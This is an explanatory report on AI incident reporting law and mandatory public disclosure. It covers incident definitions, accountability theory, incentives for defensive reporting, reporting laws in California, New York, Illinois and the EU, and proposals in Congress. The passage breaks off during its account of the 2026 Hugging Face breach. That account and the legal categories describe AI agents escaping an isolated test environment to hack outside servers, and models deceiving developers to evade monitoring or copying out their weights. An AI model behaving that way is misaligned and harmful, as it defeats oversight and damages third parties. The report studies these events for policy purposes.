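# Mandatory public disclosure of AI incident and safety-staffing records: its effects on accountability and on reporting

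## What are incident and staffing records, and how could publishing them make a company accountable?

Mandatory public disclosure would legally require companies that develop or supply AI to publish accounts of incidents in which their systems caused harm or nearly did, along with figures on the staff who work to prevent such incidents. California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report serious failures, but the reports go to officials, mostly in confidence.

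Supporters of publication hope that companies will work harder to prevent failures if the public can see them, while critics worry that companies will avoid recording them. Both expectations depend on what counts as a failure, who sees the record, and what those readers can do about it.

### What the records hold

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives a definition that later work has often borrowed. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human and legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property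 includes a company's financial loss. The harm must have happened for the event to count as an incident. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident, such as a near miss, is called a "hazard" instead.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors compile from submitted sources, uses a different definition of an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. For a near harm, the system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system must have broken the chain.

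In one of their examples, a factory robot starts to move dangerously, and a worker nearby cuts the power before it hits anyone. The database counts this as an incident, but the OECD's definition classes it as a hazard, so a tally of OECD incidents would omit it. If a robot broke one worker's arm in a year and workers cut the power in time on ten other occasions, the factory would have one incident under the OECD's definition and eleven under the database's. If the robot's own safeguard had detected the fault and shut the machine down, the database would usually leave the event out too, because the safeguard worked as designed.

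Legal definitions tend to be narrower still. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several and found that the EU's "serious incident" requires harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident" mostly does too, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm has resulted.

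The gap between definitions mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. An intrusion that costs another company money fits the OECD's definition of an incident. Yet an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

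People who agree on what an incident is can still disagree on how many occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm when one model affects many people. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous dosage to 500 patients, one honest company might file a single report and another 500.

Besides incidents, a company's error record contains the faults that engineers and monitoring software log during routine work, including those that hurt nobody. Atherton and McGregor would usually treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error rather than an incident. The error record is also likely to contain the explanation of a failure. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator needs to learn why an agent (an AI system that carries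 out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) did damage: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's written reasoning before it acted, because nobody has to disclose them.

A safety-staffing record shows how many people work on safety, what roles they hold, and how many have left. Because it measures effort, it might give warning before any harm occurs, which a list of incidents can do only if it includes near misses. It also has a definition problem, because someone must decide which engineers, lawyers and content reviewers count as safety staff. California's law requires the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their internal governance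 practices. The required contents, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), do not include staff numbers.

### Reports to officials, published totals and named reports

People use the word "disclosure" for practices that put very different information in front of very different readers.

In regulator-only reporting, a company reports to an authority that does not publish the report. In California, for example, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report is exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain it on request, but officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether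 the company was using the model internally.

An aggregate summary is a published total or digest with company names removed. From January 2027, the same Californian office must produce one every year for the legislature and the governor. A legislator might learn from it that developers reported four incidents, but not whose incidents they were, and so would not know which companies to question.

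Public release means publishing individual reports that name the company. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, has required reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Anyone can download files that give the reporting company, the make and model, the month, the road conditions and a narrative of the crash. But public release is rarely complete. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the driving software version, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, which are the fields from which an outsider could learn most about the cause.

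### The actor and the forum

Publication alone does not make a company accountable. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for this relation, because a document can be open to everyone without any particular body examining it. A press release also falls short because the company was not obliged to explain anything.

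Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, but he requires only that they be possible, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often cannot punish it, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on a minister.

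Bovens was writing about public bodies in Europe, whose duty to explain themselves is fairly well settled. A private company owes an explanation only to those whom law, contract or commercial necessity puts in a position to demand one, and they differ a good deal in what they can do:

| Forum | How it can question a company | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents, open an investigation | Seek fines, order a fix or a withdrawal |
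| Court | Compel evidence and testimony | Award damages, issue orders |
| Investors | Ask at meetings, request briefings | Vote against directors, sell |
| Customers | Ask before buying or renewing | Leave, or write conditions into a contract |
| Employees | Ask managers, often with inside knowledge | Object, resign, report to the authorities |
| Press | Put questions and publish the answers | Damage a reputation, alert the other forums |

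Reporting only to a regulator informs the regulator and leaves the other five to find out for themselves. Publishing the records can inform all six, though a customer with no alternative supplier, or a reporter whose questions go unanswered, has little influence over the company.

An early dispute under California's law shows how a forum can use published material. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the group could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and that a passage in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework. The group was able to raise questions and get an explanation, but it could not impose consequences, and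 the state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Bovens also describes two complications, both of which AI makes worse. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that different forums judge by different standards. An engineer at another company wants to know what went wrong, an investor what it will cost, and a court whether the company breached a duty. A company that must write one account for all of them has good reason to write it for the reader who can hurt it most. The second, the problem of many hands, is that it is difficult to work out who contributed what. A hospital's triage tool may combine one company's model, another company's software and settings chosen by the hospital, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). A published report filed under one name doesn't show which of them was at fault.

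### Why publication might prevent failures, and why it might hide them

The hopeful prediction is that publication makes failures more damaging to companies, so they prevent more of them. Bovens notes that people and organisations that expect a bad judgement from those they answer to adjust their policies in advance. He gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. If companies respond as the head teachers did, publication could work even when few customers read the reports.

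The more pessimistic prediction is that publication makes reporting riskier for companies, so they report less, or less frankly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few systems are meant for both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. If companies fear fines, a regulator will learn little from a scheme that encourages them to report to it directly and voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may require separate systems.

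Their example concerns voluntary reports. A legal duty removes the option of openly declining to report, but it still leaves companies plenty of discretion. Without lying, a company can put off buying better monitoring, read a vague threshold narrowly, file on the last permitted day, or have a lawyer draft the narrative. These are examples of defensive reporting, which here means detecting or classifying incidents, or timing or wording reports, so as to limit blame and liability rather than to inform.

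A law that makes incident reports public can lead a company to prevent more incidents but conceal those that still happen. Suppose that reporting an incident privately to a regulator costs a company $0.5 million in staff time and follow-up, while a concealed incident has a one-in-ten chance of coming out and would then cost $10 million. Concealment costs $1 million on average, so a company that considers only money will report the incident, and will spend up to $0.5 million to prevent each one. If the law then makes reports public, and lawsuits and lost business raise the cost of a report to $2 million, the company will conceal incidents instead. Each incident now costs it $1 million on average, so it will also spend up to that amount to prevent each one.

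In this example, the company would start reporting again if the penalty for concealment were heavier or discovery more likely. If hiding an incident cost it $3 million on average, it would report incidents and spend up to $2 million to prevent each one. Real companies are less calculating, and the engineer who decides whether to log a fault doesn't work out these costs. Still, the example suggests that the risk of being caught hiding incidents limits how much publication can deter them.

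### From events to reports

An event must pass through several stages before it appears in anyone's statistics:

**reports = events × share detected × share classed as reportable × share filed**

Suppose two firms' systems get equal use. Firm A has 100 events in a year. It detects 80% of them, classifies 80% of the detected events as reportable, and files reports on 90% of those. Firm B has 200 events. It detects 30%, classifies 50% of the detected events as reportable, and files reports on 80% of those.

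| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 200 |
| Detected | 80 | 60 |
| Classed as reportable | 64 | 30 |
| Filed | about 58 | 24 |

Firm B had twice as many failures as Firm A but filed fewer than half as many reports, so a customer who compared the published counts would choose Firm B.

The largest innocent differences between companies can be in how well they detect incidents. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later. The duty to report generally starts when a company learns of an event, so poor monitoring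 delays or prevents that duty. Consumer Reports therefore wants manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes. Software companies also fail to detect some incidents automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

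Classification errors can be honest mistakes. Under earlier versions of NHTSA's order, companies sometimes recorded driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, as fully automated driving systems, or vice versa. At the filing stage, the formula doesn't account for multiple reports of the same crash, which can occur when a company updates its report or when two companies each know something different about the crash. NHTSA supplies an identifier so that readers can match these reports.

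Because the formula multiplies its terms, readers cannot tell from a change in the number of reports which term changed. Suppose publication leads firm A to prevent a fifth of its events, but also to read the threshold more strictly, so that it classes 60% of detected events as reportable instead of 80%. Its reports fall from about 58 to about 35, a drop of 40%, which is twice the real improvement. Now suppose firm B cuts its events from 200 to 150 and installs monitoring that doubles the share it detects. Its reports rise by 50%, from 24 to 36, even though its events fell by a quarter.

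Even a perfect count of events would have to be divided by the amount of use to show which firm's systems are safer. Suppose firm A had 100 events in 10 million queries over the year and firm B had 200 in 40 million. Firm B is safer despite having more events, because its rate is 5 per million queries and firm A's is 10. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and it cautions that its published counts are not adjusted for either. For AI systems in general, the unit of use is also debatable, because a chatbot query, a patient's scan read by a model, and a day's unsupervised work by a software agent are hardly comparable in the risk they involve.

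The three shares are harder to estimate than the denominator because the missing events are not in the file. Collecting reports from several sources helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Dolbeer (2015) that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar approach for AI, with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. If an event appears in the public channel but not in the company's filings, at least one of the shares is below 100%, though an investigator would have to find out which.

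## What must AI companies report today, and how much of it does the public see?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report their most serious failures to officials. None of these laws makes the individual reports public. The largest developers must publish documents about how they manage risk, and from 2027 California must produce a yearly summary of incidents with company names removed.

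| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start | What the public gets about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same training threshold | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Annual report from a state oversight office |
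| Illinois, SB 315 | Same training threshold | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, possibly 2028 for incident reports | Redacted audit reports from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No incident reports |
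| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most provider duties | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | No incident reports |

An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model, and legislators use the total number of operations as a rough measure of capability. The measure becomes less reliable when a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing. California's incident section, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. A company could therefore have to report an incident involving its largest model but not one involving a smaller model that did the same damage.

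The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one occurred (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois wording gives a company less room to wait until an internal investigation has removed all doubt.

Penalties are small relative to the revenues of the companies that face them. Illinois and California fine only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but these laws impose no civil penalty if they don't. For a developer just above the threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, or 3%.

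Two entries in the table are uncertain. Levi and colleagues give New York a catastrophe threshold of 100 people, compared with 50 in the other states, and a condition that training cost more than $100 million. Those figures match the RAISE Act before the state amended it in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares Illinois's act with the amended New York act, describes the two definitions as virtually identical, so New York's threshold is probably 50. It is less clear when the Illinois duty to report incidents begins. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027 and delays safety frameworks and audits until 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports in a sentence about duties that begin in 2028.

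### Most reportable incidents need a victim

California's law, in the text that AGORA holds, names four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy);
- harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" becomes a reality;
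- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or injures somebody;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists much the same four for Illinois.

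The first three require actual harm. For the second, the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

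If a criminal group copies the weights of a leading model, the safeguards on the developer's servers don't protect against misuse of the copy, and the developer can't switch it off. Yet under the first limb, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California until somebody is hurt. If an agent gets out of a test environment and spends a week on other companies' servers, costing them $40 million but injuring nobody, the second limb doesn't apply because the loss is far below the threshold, and the third doesn't apply because there is no injury.

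The fourth category is the only one that could produce a warning before harm occurs, and it is the hardest to apply. The developer must first detect model behaviour that is meant to avoid detection, then decide whether it "materially" raises the risk of a catastrophe, a question on which engineers and lawyers may reasonably disagree.

Press coverage made the law's reporting requirements sound broader than they were. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report. Less than a year later, the state concluded that a cyberattack by an autonomous system fell below the law's threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

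### Europe asks for more, also in confidence

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Under the Act, a "serious incident" also requires harm, but many more kinds of harm qualify, including a death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants could therefore cause a serious incident in Europe, but none of the three American laws would cover it.

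After reporting, the provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. California's incident section imposes none of these duties, and a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report.

Article 73 has little effect for now because the EU's rules for high-risk AI have not yet started to apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 on a set of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that delays them. They will now start in December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Makers of AI medical devices already report malfunctions under separate EU rules, so for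 them Article 73 will add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

Article 55 already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign and use to demonstrate compliance, gives the details. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, even if no one is injured.

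Reports under the Code are also more detailed than Californian ones. California's form covers only a few basic facts and a short statement of what happened. A report under the Code covers the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, an analysis of the root cause, the company's response, and any related patterns from its monitoring, including data on near misses. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. An official could learn from these reports why a failure happened, which a Californian form could leave out and still be complete.

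The public sees neither kind of report. The AI Act requires the authorities that receive these reports to protect confidential information and trade secrets, and neither article makes them publish what they receive.

### What becomes of a Californian report

Developers in California file incident reports through a confidential portal run by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the law, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

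Because of that difference, the office does not have to read outsiders' reports, which makes them a weaker check on the companies' own filings. The annual summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so an unread report will not appear there.

The public-records exemption for incident reports also covers employees' disclosures under the law's whistleblower provisions and the summaries that large developers must send the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use. These reports may be the most informative documents the state receives, because a developer may run its most capable models internally well before it releases them.

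Before officials pass an incident report to the legislature or another part of government, they must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators might receive reports with passages blacked out because a company had called those passages trade secrets.

The first annual summary isn't due until January 1, 2027. In August 2026, its entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed. The office's reporting page gives no running total, so an outsider can't tell from these official pages how many reports, if any, the law's first year has produced.

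The summary may never reveal much. It must omit company names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Very few companies train models of this size, so if the office wrote that one developer had lost control of a model during internal use in March, reporters could identify it with a few phone calls. To keep developers anonymous, the office may have to cut the details that would make the summary useful.

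### What companies publish about themselves

The public documents describe how a company intends to manage risk rather than what went wrong. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and any frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The law sets no standard for what these documents must achieve. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, a developer only has to say whether it addresses catastrophic risks and, if so, how.

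Illinois will require independent audits, which neither of the other states does. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must explain each way the company departed from the law. Since that includes failing to report a critical safety incident, an Illinois audit could be the first public document to reveal that a named developer had hidden one. However, the auditor would first have to find the incident, and the company itself redacts the published copy.

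The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled periodically by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they voluntarily disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition revised its questions and added companies that it had not scored before. The differences between companies are more informative than the fall in the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that commercial developers can disclose much more than most of them choose to.

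The 2025 edition found that companies disclosed especially little about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and impact of their models after release. Incident reports fall in the last category. Readers would also need usage figures, which companies do not publish, to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

Companies sometimes publish accounts of particular failures. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes three such disclosures, made within about two weeks by Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents broke into outside systems. Hugging Face later released a technical timeline. Each company chose what to include, and no rule required any of them to answer questions afterwards.

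### Proposals to widen the duty

The break-ins persuaded politicians in California and Washington that the threshold was too high. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had already called on the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, Chen reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

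On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. These are proposals for legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". As CalMatters describes it, the wider reporting would go to government agencies, so officials would get more information sooner but the public would not.

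In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a wider version of the Californian duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the bill kept the four-part structure but dropped the injury requirement from two parts. Companies would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. Both of the invented cases above, the stolen weights and the $40 million escape, would therefore have to be reported. The report would still only have to give the date, why the incident qualified and whether internal use was involved, with anything more left to later regulation. It would go to the Commerce Department in confidence. Trahan has since revised the bill.

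A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI developers to report warning signs before harm occurs. Moran introduced it on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tries to evade oversight or resist shutdown, about stolen weights, and about signs that a model could attack critical infrastructure or speed up the development of more powerful AI. Because some of these triggers are capabilities rather than events, a developer might have to report what it finds the first time it tests a model. For the most serious reports, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

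Small differences in definition could defeat the purpose of such a bill. Moran also sponsors, with the Democrat Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It came two days after OpenAI acknowledged responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, but apparently would not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead rely on a voluntary reporting system.

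Two of the strongest recent proposals rely less on what companies say about themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act as of December 4. None of the three bills is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability gives a company more reason to prevent failures, but also more reason not to record them. Resident evaluators would make leaving failures out of the record riskier, since an official might already have seen them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft has one Republican backer.

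### Should one federal rule replace the states' rules?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own substantive duties on frontier developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency, displacing much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In a summary dated November 19, Trahan changed the plan so that the Act would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state rules.

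Anthropic took a different position in a draft federal bill that it shared with congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting, risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's reporting, lists the same three areas. If Congress passed such a bill, California could no longer require its own incident reports at any threshold.

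Supporters of a single rule have a practical case. Once the New York and Illinois duties are both in force, a developer will owe each state a report within 72 hours of reasonably concluding that a critical safety incident has occurred. California will require one within 15 days, and the EU may require one within two, five, ten or fifteen days, on a different form and under a different definition of an incident. Engineers who could be containing the damage may spend those days briefing lawyers. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement carried by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, praised the original FRONTIER Act for setting clear, uniform standards in place of a state-by-state patchwork.

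Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, made a more political argument, which thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a stronger national policy, but that incident reporting is one area where a common standard makes sense. Cimino added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere, and said that the company would revise the language.

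Critics replied that the draft did not offer the stronger policy. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, said the draft was weaker than existing state laws in places, including on reporting deadlines and internal use. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected this and other objections, along with a milder verdict from the lawyer Charlie Bullock. He thought the bill was reasonable on the whole, and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information but weaker in other respects.

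State laws already include a remedy for duplicate paperwork, which is a legitimate complaint. California may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then comply with California's rule by following the federal one instead of filing with the state. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, although Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits. A strong federal rule would therefore end most of the duplication among the states without overriding their laws. An override would add protection for companies when the federal rule is weaker than the states' rules, but officials would then learn less than they do now.

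### Would a broader mandate gather anything useful?

Some critics object to the mandates themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and collect unnecessary information. He said disclosure rules can backfire and "not produce information that's all that useful". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained that SB 53 would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms.

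Thierer's objection would be strong against a rule that required a report for every wrong answer, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes mistakes constantly and an office with a small staff could not keep up with the reports. It is much weaker against the American laws now in force or due to start, which require so little that they are more likely to produce no reports than too many. The Chamber of Progress's complaint also applies poorly to the duty to report incidents, since three of the duty's four categories apply only after demonstrable harm.

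The two sides also agree on more than it seems. Thierer would accept a focused rule for critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, suggested requiring reports only for high-consequence events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The remaining dispute is over a fairly small group of events, mainly stolen weights and escaped agents that have not yet hurt anyone. These events should be rare enough for officials to read every report, and each could be a sign of something much worse to come, so the case for mandatory reporting looks strong.

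Supporters of mandates want the information for different purposes. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want reports as evidence for policymakers, who risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. They think California's law depends on early choices, including how incident reports are sorted, and that the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments would still apply if the reports stayed confidential.

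Others need the information to reach the public. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. He said passengers trust airlines because the government collects accident records and knows how safe flying is per mile. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, said that when firms hide security breaches, only the attackers know about them. Colman also expects suppliers to fix more problems in advance if they know their business customers will have to disclose them. Those customers and suppliers cannot act on a confidential report to a state office.

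Lawsuits are the hardest issue for both sides. Thierer warned that incident reports could invite litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would struggle to become law. Jeanmarie answered that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because a company that reported, learned from others' incidents and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. That defence depends on the company having made the improvements. If it reported a fault in March, didn't fix it and hurt someone in June, the March report would be strong evidence for the injured person.

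## Did the reporting laws work when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026?

The reporting laws did very little in the United States. AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing broke into the systems of at least five other organisations, and no American law required the developers to report the break-ins. The public found out from a victim, the developers themselves and journalists. In Europe, OpenAI filed an incident report about a different event, but the European Commission would not say when the report arrived.

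### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards on a set of problems called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

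The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement. The company believed an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know whose model the system used.

OpenAI didn't know either that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. It was asking as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to the breach the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

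### Did California's law require a report?

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category of critical safety incident that could apply is the one covering a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three elements, all of which must be present.

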